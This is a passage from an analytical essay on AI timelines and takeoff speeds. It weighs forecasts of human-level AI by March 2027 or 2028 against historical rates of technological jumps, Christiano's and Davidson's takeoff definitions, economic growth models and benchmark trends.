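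Anthropic may also slow itself down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes that Amodei has called for a slower pace. At the end of November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. The wait could lengthen over time, and the company has also postponed training its next model.

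A two-week wait makes little difference when new models are months apart. But Greenblatt's path allows only about a month between automated AI research and powerful AI, so one such wait would take up about half of that time. The early date depends on AI rapidly improving its successors, and Anthropic now plans to slow that process.

### What another year is worth

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, announced the date in 2025 as an internal goal that the company used for planning, and said that it might be quite wrong. The goal is also less demanding than Anthropic's powerful AI, which has to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields rather than just do AI research.

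Even with Anthropic's higher bar, moving the date from March 2027 to March 2028 greatly reduces the speed-up needed. In October 2025, when Greenblatt's path begins, the extra year would have reduced it from three or four times the pace he expected to about two times. By November 2026, the extra year reduced it from 7.5 times to 1.9 times, a larger drop because only four months remained before the earlier date. OpenAI's bar, automating AI research, is lower. If reaching it takes six months less progress than powerful AI, a speed-up of 1.5 times would be enough.

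These figures are averages, and AI's judgment may need a larger speed-up than the rest of its abilities. In April 2026 Greenblatt thought that, at its current rate of improvement, AI was at least several years from matching the best researchers' sense of which experiments are worth running. If "several" means four, this skill would have to improve at about twice its past rate to reach that level by March 2028, and at more than four times its past rate to reach it by March 2027. He also thought that AI could speed up research a good deal before reaching that level, by doing months of work on projects where people supply the ideas.

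## How often has technology jumped this far?

As of November 2026, reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would require a jump worth about 26 months of recent progress, unless the gap is shorter than it looks or progress speeds up sharply. Leaving aside those two possibilities, the forecast is no more likely than a jump of that size, so it helps to know how often such jumps happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within two years. She sees a 10% chance that the gap is short enough for ordinary progress to close it and a 15% chance that a speed-up will close it, so a jump has to account for the other 25 percentage points. If large enough jumps occur at random about once every ten years, the chance of at least one in two years is about 18%, and her 50% is a little too high. If they occur once in a thousand years, the chance is 0.2%, and she should lower her 50%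 to about 25%.

### Counting past jumps

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas of technology, including building heights, book prices and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions. Some came from acquaintances, some from strangers who answered a question online or hoped for a reward, and others from searches for images of graphs with abrupt changes. The researchers chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it equaled.

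| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Over 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Over 10 years and a clear break with the trend | 20 | 16 |
| Over 100 years and a clear break with the trend | 14 | 12 |

Most of the 88 jumps come from trends so noisy or sparse that a jump is not very surprising. One event can also cause jumps on several measures, and only ten events caused the 14 jumps in the bottom row. Even so, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

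On average, a trend had one clear hundred-year jump per thousand years, or about a 0.5% chance in any five-year period. That rate is probably too low for modern times, because some trends go back thousands of years. Grace lists 15 events that caused clear jumps of more than ten years, and all but one, an Egyptian pyramid, came after 1850. If every trend had covered the whole period since 1850, there would have been one such event per trend about every 460 years. Many trends cover less of that period, so the true modern rate is somewhat higher.

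The choice of trends pushes the estimate in the other direction. AI Impacts was looking for jumps when it chose them, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader list of 50 technologies and finds plausible "big" jumps in 12 of them. If closer study confirmed a clear hundred-year jump in a third of those, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The 8% covers a technology's entire history, so spreading it evenly over the seventy or so years since AI research began gives about 0.6% per five years, close to the figure from AI Impacts' average.

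### The atomic bomb and the first Atlantic flight

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps in the study. Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match the explosion from one kilogram of the material. Over about a thousand years, that number rose from around 0.5 to 2. In 1945 the Fat Man bomb reached about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of earlier progress, and more than 3,000 years even with a different choice of trend.

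Nuclear weapons may not have been a jump in explosive power per dollar. An early bomb cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 dollars, and was as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. That is almost $17,000 per ton, or $111,000 including development, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper for the same explosive power.

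*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) rejects one possible explanation for this in the case of the atomic bomb, namely that people take up a technology as soon as it becomes worthwhile, when it is still only slightly better than the alternatives. A few years before the bomb was used, most physicists did not think such a weapon possible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant fraction of national income.

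The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how a jump can come from gradual progress. Ocean liners had been getting faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in 1919, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that their flight put the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend.

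Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not yet fly the necessary 1,600 miles, so none of their progress over the next 16 years affected the Atlantic record. When their range became long enough, the record reflected all their gains in speed at once.

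Grace thinks that an observer could have predicted the similar jump of 1957, when the first intercontinental missiles far outpaced aircraft. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, and rockets were gaining speed more quickly than planes. But the observer would have had to follow rockets as well as the fastest existing way of crossing the Atlantic.

Human-level AI also has a threshold of this kind, because it arrives only when AI's weakest skill is good enough. Progress on that last skill could suddenly let AI replace people in many jobs, even if none of its skills had improved abruptly. AI Impacts replies that one technology often replaces another without a large jump, partly because people usually use the new technology alongside the old one first. People already work with AI in this way, so some of its gains show up before it can do whole jobs.

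### Does the measure decide the answer?

One objection is that almost any invention, like the bomb, looks abrupt on some measure and smooth on another, so a researcher could get whatever answer she wanted by choosing the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, caused a jump in the speed of sending a short message equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and for messages of more than about 1,400 words, a ship was faster.

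The shape of the trend can matter just as much. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which is around 400 years of progress at once on an exponential trend. On the ever-steepening curve that fits the size of warships, the jump is only 11 to 13 years. A trend can also look clearer in hindsight. *Description vs simulated prediction* notes that when people invented flight, it was unclear whether steamships' progress was linear or exponential. Later data made that clearer, so a jump calculated today may be larger or smaller than the surprise at the time.

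Grace replies that progress is probably smoother on the measures people care about, because people search hard for improvements to those and usually find many small ones. The study offers some support for this. Sixteen of its trends track a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and they average 4.6 jumps of over ten years per trend. Another six track how well a product does its main job, and they had only two such jumps in total, neither over a hundred years.

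This reply would be circular if people decided which measures mattered after seeing which were smooth. Human-level AI avoids this problem because it is defined in advance by how much of people's cognitive work AI can do, which is much closer to how well a product does its job than to a single feature. However, six trends are too few to be confident about, and a measure that people care a great deal about can still jump. One plane could deliver an atomic bomb, while conventional bombs of the same total power needed a great many planes, and Grace suspects that the cost of delivering explosives fell more abruptly than the cost of making them.

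### Smaller jumps in a faster field

AI Impacts ignores jumps equal to ten years of progress or less, but the forecasts for AI require jumps of only a few years. If time horizons double every four months, a ten-year jump contains 30 doublings and would take AI from 16-hour tasks to tasks of about eight million work-years. AI would pass any plausible human level long before that. The rarity of century-long jumps in shipbuilding is therefore weak evidence against a two-year jump in AI.

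Besides chess, the study covered one other AI trend, image recognition, and found no jump of over ten years there either. The AlexNet system of 2012, which helped start the modern boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

A more recent candidate is o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, released in September 2024. On Epoch's index, it scored 135.9. The previous best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130.0 three months earlier, and GPT-4 had scored 125.8 in March 2023. The pace between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives the size of the jump:

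**past pace = (130.0 − 125.8) ÷ 1.25 years ≈ 3.4 points a year**

**jump = (135.9 − 130.0) ÷ 3.4 − 0.25 ≈ 1.5 years**

This is probably an overestimate. Progress was unusually slow after GPT-4, and Epoch's figure for the whole period before April 2024 is about 8 points a year. At that pace, the jump equals half a year of progress. A line rising from GPT-4 at 8 points a year would have reached about 138 by September 2024, slightly above o1-preview's score. So o1-preview may have made up for a slow year as much as it broke with the trend.

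Powerful AI by March 2027 would need a much larger jump than even a year and a half of progress. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, 26 months of progress is more than 32 points, or over five times the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview. Greenblatt's guess that trend-breaking advances in automated software engineering happen about once every ten years fits the index's steady rise since September 2024, but a few years of data are not enough to confirm it.

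The faster pace after o1-preview fits a pattern in older technologies. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity from around 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7. Grace compared the trends quickly and says the comparison needs checking. If the pattern holds, reaching human-level AI by a near date might take a smaller jump than the simple formula implies, because faster progress afterwards could cover part of the remaining gap.

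### Why ARC-AGI-3 seems to show a much larger jump

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI into unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The test was new and AI could barely do any of it, so there was no meaningful past rate to compare this gain with. If the best score had previously been rising by half a percentage point a year, the gain would equal more than 120 years of progress. But Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and at the average pace between March and July, the further rise to 62.7% would have taken only about three months.

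A score near zero can also hide a lot of progress. On a test that requires ten correct steps in a row, an AI that gets each step right 20% of the time will almost never pass. At 60% per step, it still passes only 0.6% of the time, so tripling its per-step reliability has hardly changed its score. At 95% per step, it passes 60% of the time, so steady improvement on each step would look like years of failure followed by sudden success.

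Benchmark designers make this pattern more likely by choosing tasks that current AI cannot do, since a test that AI could already half solve would be less useful to them. New tests therefore tend to begin just before scores rise steeply. Some of the measured gain may also come from the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

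GPT-6 Astra can do things that no model could do in March, so the progress was real. But we cannot tell from the score how many years of ordinary progress this represents. Epoch's index, which has a longer history, stayed close to its recent trend during the same months.

### Is AI an exception?

History may be a poor guide if AI differs from other technologies in some important way. In 1940, centuries of data on gunpowder and TNT would have been almost useless for predicting the power of an atomic bomb, while basic knowledge of nuclear physics would have helped a great deal. Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky, has argued that we should likewise judge AI by how intelligence works rather than by how other inventions developed.

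Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2021, asks why we should expect a break in AI in particular. Batteries, solar panels and computers also depend on facts that nobody fully knows in advance, and in most years they improve much as they did before. Someone who predicts a jump in AI needs an argument that would not also have predicted jumps in all of those. Bensinger and Yudkowsky think human intelligence provides such an argument.

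Apes and humans are close in evolutionary terms. Human brains are larger than chimpanzees' but have a similar design, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. If a few modest evolutionary changes produced that difference, a small improvement to an AI system might also make it vastly more capable.

AI Impacts doubts that evolution was optimising for the abilities humans excel at. Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, and by that standard early humans may not have been far ahead of other apes. Much of our later success may also have come from language and sharing knowledge among many people, rather than from much greater individual intelligence.

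Christiano similarly argues that evolution did not reward skill at science or engineering, so that skill could remain undeveloped for a long time and then rise quickly. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from useful abilities and work on them constantly. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so he expects somebody to build and sell nearly human-level AI before anyone builds human-level AI.

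His reply works better for some skills than others. Companies can train AI much more directly on programming than on choosing good research questions. AI's research judgment may therefore improve mainly as a by-product of training for other things, which is closer to how evolution gave humans the ability to do engineering. If a large jump is still to come, it seems more likely in research judgment than in coding.

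Another version of the ape argument is that if a brain three times larger made humans so much more capable than apes, running AI on more computers might bring similarly outsized gains. AI Impacts answers that if adding hardware were cheap and effective, developers would have done it early, so they would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time AI neared human level. Adding more would cause a jump only if it suddenly started working for some other reason.

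A single missing insight might cause such a jump in AI. Nuclear fission did this for explosives by giving access to a source of energy far more concentrated than any chemical reaction. An equivalent discovery about intelligence could make earlier progress in AI irrelevant. But AI Impacts notes that researchers might already have the crucial idea in deep learning, the method behind today's systems. In that case, the remaining work would mostly be adding computing power and making adjustments, which people would ordinarily expect to bring steadier progress.

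Christiano also doubts that one idea will be enough. Valuable technology generally takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it is, the more people are already trying to improve it. The Wright brothers could find something others had missed partly because few people were working on flight and there was little money in it. AI now attracts thousands of researchers and earns its leading companies well over $100 billion a year. An overlooked idea is therefore less likely, but still possible, because most of those researchers are improving similar systems and could all be missing the same thing.

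Some people expect a jump simply because the owner of the first human-level system can quickly make many copies of it. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied this way. A new music player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copies of the first human-level AI would likewise mostly replace copies of the system before it. Copying could make a jump more consequential, but only if the new system was already far better than the last.

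AI Impacts found that none of these arguments justified putting the chance of a jump in AI much above the rate for technology in general. It called that rate "extremely low" when it had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. It later counted more, which raises the rate but did not change its replies to the arguments about AI itself.

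## If change is to be gradual, how soon can human-level AI come?

If large jumps are as rare in AI as they have been in other technologies, human-level AI will probably arrive gradually, which takes time. We can set one limit on how soon it could come without knowing the gap or the past rate of progress, both of which the jump formula requires.

The limit follows from the order of events. Before AI can do all of people's cognitive work, it will presumably pass through an intermediate stage, such as being able to do a fifth of it. If AI has not reached that stage today, the whole passage from there to human level has to fit into the time before the forecast date:

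**length of the passage < years until the forecast date**

If human-level AI is three years away and the stage still lies ahead, the passage from the stage to human-level AI must therefore take less than three years. A passage of at least five years would put human-level AI at least five years away, plus the time AI needs to reach the stage.

The same limit applies to probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the stage lies ahead and thinks there is a 30% chance that the passage will take less than three years. She can't consistently give human-level AI more than a 30% chance of arriving within three years. If she also thinks the stage is at least a year away, her limit falls to the chance that the passage will take less than two years.

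The limit is reliable only if the stage is well chosen. If AI could skip the stage, we could infer nothing about the date from the fact that AI hasn't reached it yet. And if AI passed the stage two years ago, and getting from there to human level takes five years, human-level AI could arrive in three years.

### Four years before one

The best-known stage of this kind is economic. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output, the total value of what the world produces, would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. Such a takeoff could still be quick by other standards. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days.

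World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year. If a four-year doubling began today and a one-year doubling followed immediately, the one-year doubling would end five years from now.

A smoother path gives a similar answer. Suppose that the growth rate is multiplied by x each year. The logarithm of output then rises in proportion to x − 1 over the next year, and in proportion to 1 − 1/x⁴ over the previous four. For output to have doubled in those four years before it doubles in one, the rise over the four years must be at least as large:

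**1 − 1/x⁴ ≥ x − 1**

This holds only if x is at most about 1.93, so the growth rate can nearly double each year. Growth of 3% would become about 6% after one year, 12% after two and 24% after three. The first one-year doubling would begin a little over four years from now and end a year later, in early 2032.

Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should also come before the first two-year doubling. This condition is much stricter, because the growth rate can then rise by only about 39% a year, and the first one-year doubling ends about ten years from now. A comment on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* interprets the definition as a rule that each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before. If the last doubling took 23 years, the next would take at least six and the one after that at least 1.4, so at least seven years would pass before output could start doubling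 in under a year.

The added eight-year condition also rules out some growth that meets the four-year condition but that few people would call gradual. The four-year interval can include years that have already passed, so after three years of 3% growth, output could grow by 83% in the next year and double the year after.

These dates are for the first one-year doubling of output, which need not coincide with human-level AI. If that doubling comes two years after human-level AI, the smooth path allows human-level AI by early 2030 under the four-year condition alone, or by late 2034 under both conditions. Human-level AI in March 2028 would fit the smooth four-year path only if the first one-year doubling came four years later. Most people who expect human-level AI that soon therefore have to expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, or think that the economy will respond slowly.

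### Why output may miss the change

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using economic output at all to measure progress in AI. Growth is an effect of AI's abilities and may follow them by years, while companies design products, build factories and compete with established firms. He compares forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

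In one of his scenarios, companies take several years to put new AI to use. Research progress is visibly rapid and early AI products are very profitable, so the takeoff is gradual in most of the ways that matter. But by the time the early products have spread, far more powerful AI exists, and economic growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. In another scenario, human-level AI arrives suddenly but costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so the economy speeds up slowly. Measured by output, the first takeoff would look fast and the second slow, the opposite of how AI itself developed.

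Even without delays, AI could grow smoothly for years before it had much effect on total output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $135 billion, can serve as a rough starting size for the AI part. Suppose this part triples every year while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

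| Years from now | AI's output | Growth of world output in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | 4% |
| 3 | $3.6 trillion | 5% |
| 4 | $11 trillion | 9% |
| 5 | $33 trillion | 19% |
| 6 | $98 trillion | 43% |
| 7 | $295 trillion | 87% |

AI's output grows 27-fold in the first three years, but world growth reaches just 5%. Three years later, world growth is 43%. This path barely qualifies as slow by Christiano's four-year condition, because the four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI's output multiplied by more than about 3.2 each year, takeoff would count as fast. OpenAI's revenue has been growing a little more slowly than that and Anthropic's much faster, so whether takeoff counts as slow or fast could depend on which company's growth rate one projects forward. The example is crude, because some AI revenue replaces other spending,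 and AI could make people's remaining work more valuable.

Regulation can also keep progress from showing up in economic output. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how much of AI's early ability would ever reach the economy. Yudkowsky pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. He expected output to stay near its trend until AI was powerful enough to get around such obstacles, and then to depart from the trend abruptly.

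Kokotajlo also cares about when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could happen before growth speeds up, just as European empires had taken control of the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, well before industrialisation accelerated world growth. He would rather judge the speed of takeoff by factors such as whether people have seen smaller failures first, whether they are worried about the risk, and whether several groups have comparable AI.

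His objection applies to two arguments about when transformative AI will come. He had heard people argue that anyone who gave it a 50% chance by 2032 should also give nearly a 50% chance that world output would be growing by 8% a year by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8%, so anyone who accepted this reasoning should now expect transformative AI later than they did before. Others told him that it must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already have large economic effects. Both arguments fail if several years can pass between AI gaining an ability and that ability affecting output. They would be stronger if they relied on something AI must be able to do before it reaches human level.

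### Davidson's 20% stage

Tom Davidson defined such a stage in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. The definition doesn't require anyone to have made the changes, so it avoids most of the delay that worried Kokotajlo.

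The choice of 20% was somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought that AI might reach 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and that at 50% it might already be transforming the world. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

He measured the distance between the two stages in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much as the 20% stage, or four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight orders was plausible. The language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, or about five orders. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about two.

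If current AI is still below the 20% stage, the distance from that stage to full automation can't exceed the distance from current AI to full automation. Davidson's median guess was that full automation would take 10³⁶ training operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10²⁴, which left a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude. He doubted that even 10²⁷ would be enough for the 20% stage, so he lowered the limit to nine orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander works through the same steps with rounder numbers on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

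A limit of nine orders of magnitude hardly constrains a best guess of four, but the limit matters if human-level AI is easier to build. If full automation needed only 10³⁰ operations and 10²⁷ were too few to reach the 20% stage, the passage from that stage to full automation could cover at most three orders. Davidson's simulations excluded combinations that exceeded the limit, which lowered the median distance from 4 orders to about 3.3 and the median length of the passage from about five years to four. He then allowed for the possibility that AI research was easier to automate than other work, which lowered the median length to about three years.

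An easier problem also makes the transition faster in Davidson's model. Developers can speed up training by using a larger share of the world's AI chips, and if AI reaches the 20% stage early, that share is still small and can grow a lot. Davidson estimated that even without AI helping with the research, developers could cover two orders of magnitude in two or three years, compared with about eight years for four.

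He produced his figures when he expected full automation around 2043 and slower growth in computation than has since occurred. He expected human investment alone to raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, once investors grasped AI's potential. At recent rates, better algorithms and more training computation together raise it about 13.5-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. Covering four orders of magnitude at that pace would take about three and a half years.

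If AI has not yet reached the 20% stage, each forecast date limits how much effective compute can grow between that stage and human-level AI.

| Full automation by | Growth in effective compute from November 2026, at the recent pace | Growth at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 2.4-fold | 6-fold |
| March 2028 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| November 2030 | 33,000-fold | 1 billion-fold |

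Full automation by March 2027 would require AI to go from automating 20% of tasks to all of them with only 2.4 times as much effective compute, or 6 times as much if compute grew twice as fast as it has recently. Both are less than the tenfold increase at the low end of Davidson's range. By March 2028, the increase would be within his range but far below his best guess of 10,000-fold. November 2030 would leave enough time for that increase at the recent pace, provided AI could automate 20% of tasks within about half a year.

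Davidson's probabilities for how long AI will take to get from the 20% stage to full automation give another limit. After adjusting the simulations by his own judgment, he gave a 20% chance that it would take less than 0.8 years and a 50% chance that it would take less than three. Someone who accepts those figures, and is sure that AI is still below the 20% stage, can't give full automation more than a 20% chance by September 2027 or a 50% chance by late 2029.

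### Has AI reached 20%?

In 2023 Davidson thought AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because the AI market was worth only $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Even then, Astral Codex Ten remarked that the three-year estimate would have been less worrying to anyone who was sure AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs.

Davidson's rule of thumb is that automating 1% of cognitive tasks should add about $0.5 trillion a year to output. OpenAI and Anthropic's $135 billion is about a quarter of that. If AI costs a tenth as much as people doing the same work, $135 billion buys work worth $1.35 trillion, or about 2.5% of the world's labour income. For AI to have already reached the 20% stage, it would have to be capable of eight times as much profitable work as it does now, and organisations would have to be able to introduce it within a year.

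That is possible, since companies adopt new technology slowly, but other evidence makes it doubtful. OpenAI's agents finish less than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and the work in many jobs is harder to check than research at an AI company. Programming, where AI is strongest, accounts for a small part of the world's wages. AI has probably not reached the 20% stage across the economy, though nobody has measured this directly, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that measuring it would be hard.

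AI research itself may be different. Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, which would put AI past the 20% stage there by August 2026. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's ratings are uncertain and Davidson's measure also includes the design of computer hardware.

He expected the transition to take longer when measured from the automation of 20% of research tasks, since AI would reach that point sooner. His median was five years, with a 20% chance of less than two years and a 10% chance of less than one. If the transition began in August 2026, the median date for fully automated research would be August 2031. From the same start, OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would require a transition of 19 months, which by his estimates has a 10% to 20% chance.

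Those odds may now be too low. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Although the last tasks may be much harder than the first, that is a fast start to a transition he expected to take five years.

### A cause of early arrival, but evidence for a late one

People who expect a slow takeoff may have reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because early AI that is good enough to earn money attracts investment and talent, and it can help with research. In Davidson's model, if the difficulty of full automation stays the same, shortening the period between 20% and full automation by two years delays full automation by about three. This is because AI reaches the 20% stage later and has less time to speed up its own development.

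Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, once drew this conclusion but changed his mind. He still thinks a slow takeoff would make human-level AI arrive sooner. But someone who expects a slow takeoff can argue that human-level AI must be some way off because AI can't yet do some particular thing, such as earn a trillion dollars a year or match the competence of a bee. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can't rely on that argument, because AI might acquire the missing ability and reach human level at almost the same time. Shlegeris concluded that, overall, arguments for a fast takeoff should make people expect human-level AI sooner. He thinks this explains why the people he knows who expect a slow takeoff also tend to expect a late one.

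Whether he is right depends on the size of each effect. Suppose that in sudden worlds, human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so the average wait is 10 years. In gradual worlds, useful early AI shortens each wait by 10%, so the dates range over the next 18 years and the average wait is 9 years. Suppose also that in gradual worlds, AI always earns a trillion dollars a year at least four years before it reaches human level.

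AI does not yet earn that much, so in gradual worlds human-level AI is at least four years away. The average wait in those worlds rises to 11 years, while in sudden worlds it remains 10. Expecting gradual change therefore now means expecting a later date, even though gradual change still brings human-level AI sooner at any given level of difficulty. If useful early AI brought each arrival forward by 20%, the average waits would be equal, and at 30% the wait would again be shorter in gradual worlds.

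A reply to Shlegeris made the same distinction with a mathematical model. One parameter sets how abruptly AI begins to improve itself, and another sets the intelligence threshold for human-level AI. When the threshold was fixed, a gradual version of the model reached it at 1.5 on the model's time scale, while the most abrupt version reached it after 2. The reply suggested varying the threshold, so that every version starts from today's level but more abrupt versions have a lower threshold. If AI can become transformative suddenly, it may be close to doing so even though it seems unimpressive now.

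Suppose that AI's level of ability doubles every five years without help from AI. If human level is four times today's level, an abrupt world gets there in ten years. In a gradual world, AI's help makes progress a third faster, so the same distance takes seven and a half years. But if the threshold for human level in the abrupt world is only twice today's level, that world gets there in five years, before the gradual one. The person who replied was unsure how to calculate how far the threshold should move, but thought Shlegeris was right about the overall effect.

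A counterexample in the comments on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* depends in the same way on what is held fixed. Suppose that, without help from AI, the world would be halfway to human-level AI in 20 years whether change is gradual or sudden. If change is sudden, human-level AI follows at once, so it arrives in 20 years. If change is gradual, the second half would take another ten years, but useful early AI shortens that to five, so human-level AI arrives in 25 years.

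Yudkowsky made a related complaint about Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. According to both men, the effects come sooner only relative to when superintelligence becomes possible, which depends on how AI's abilities grow. People who expected a slow takeoff usually placed AI's large effects further from 2021 than Yudkowsky did.

Ajeya Cotra also expects slower takeoff to go with later dates. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she adds that people who expect AGI in only a year or two often mean a less capable system by "AGI". This makes their takeoff look longer, because it includes the time that system needs to improve. An early date for "AGI" is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff if "AGI" means something short of human-level AI.

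### What AI can't do yet

A slow takeoff would bring human-level AI sooner partly because useful AI would attract investment, but the investment has arrived well before the useful AI. Davidson assumed that spending would surge when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to raise capital spending by 77% in a year. The more developers can already spend, the less additional money a gradual path would bring them, which weakens the case that gradual change leads to an earlier date.

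The argument that human-level AI is far away because of what AI can't yet do has also changed. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach a trillion dollars a year by mid-2028 if it tripled each year, or by autumn 2027 if it grew at Anthropic's rate. Once it does, people can no longer cite the lack of such revenue as evidence that human-level AI is far away. Comparing AI with a bee has always been an unclear test, because AI can write a compiler, which no bee can do, but still struggles to fly and forage in an unfamiliar field.

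*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from about the start of 2025, gives a longer list of signs that AI able to replace people in more than 95% of economic activity is only a few years away. If it is, there should be major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

Several items on the list have appeared. The list included a possible superhuman score on a very hard test such as FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The list also included agents that could keep to a plan for several hours, which the best agents now often do, and continued rapid growth in spending on data centres.

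Other signs are less clear. On the post's fast path, reasoning improves on tasks without clear right and wrong answers, such as preparing a marketing campaign from a company's internal records, but METR still finds AI weaker where success depends on judgment. The fast path also includes at least one fundamental new technique a year, preferably one that lets AI keep learning from experience, but Hassabis still considers continued learning unsolved. The record fits the fast path only partly, but much better than it fits the post's slow scenario, in which agents remain mostly disappointing well past 2030.

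Some of the missing abilities are also better evidence than others that AI is still below human level. AI can't do all of people's cognitive work unless it can learn a new job over several months, so the lack of that ability shows that it hasn't reached human level. Not having earned a trillion dollars is weaker evidence, because a developer might keep human-level AI for internal use or customers might be slow to adopt it. A comment on *For every choice of AGI difficulty* notes that a company whose models are improving very quickly may not bother to build products around each one.

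Once AI can learn on the job, human-level AI could follow quickly or take years. Yudkowsky compares AI to the first nuclear reactor, which was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it could. If AI is like that, learning on the job could be the last missing piece, and human-level AI could come next year even though AI lacks that ability today. If the ability first appears in a weak form and takes four years to match a person's, human-level AI can't arrive before late 2030.

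## Could a later date bring the more abrupt change?

A later date gives ordinary progress more time to reach human-level AI, but it could also make what follows more abrupt, because the world will have had more time to build computers. If human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, someone who finds the idea in 2040 will have far more hardware to use it on than someone who finds it in 2030. They could run many more copies of the new system, or train a much larger one.

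Researchers call such unused capacity an overhang. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, applies the term to cases where new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than earlier ones did. AGI might then need only a small fraction of the available hardware, so its owners could run many copies of it.

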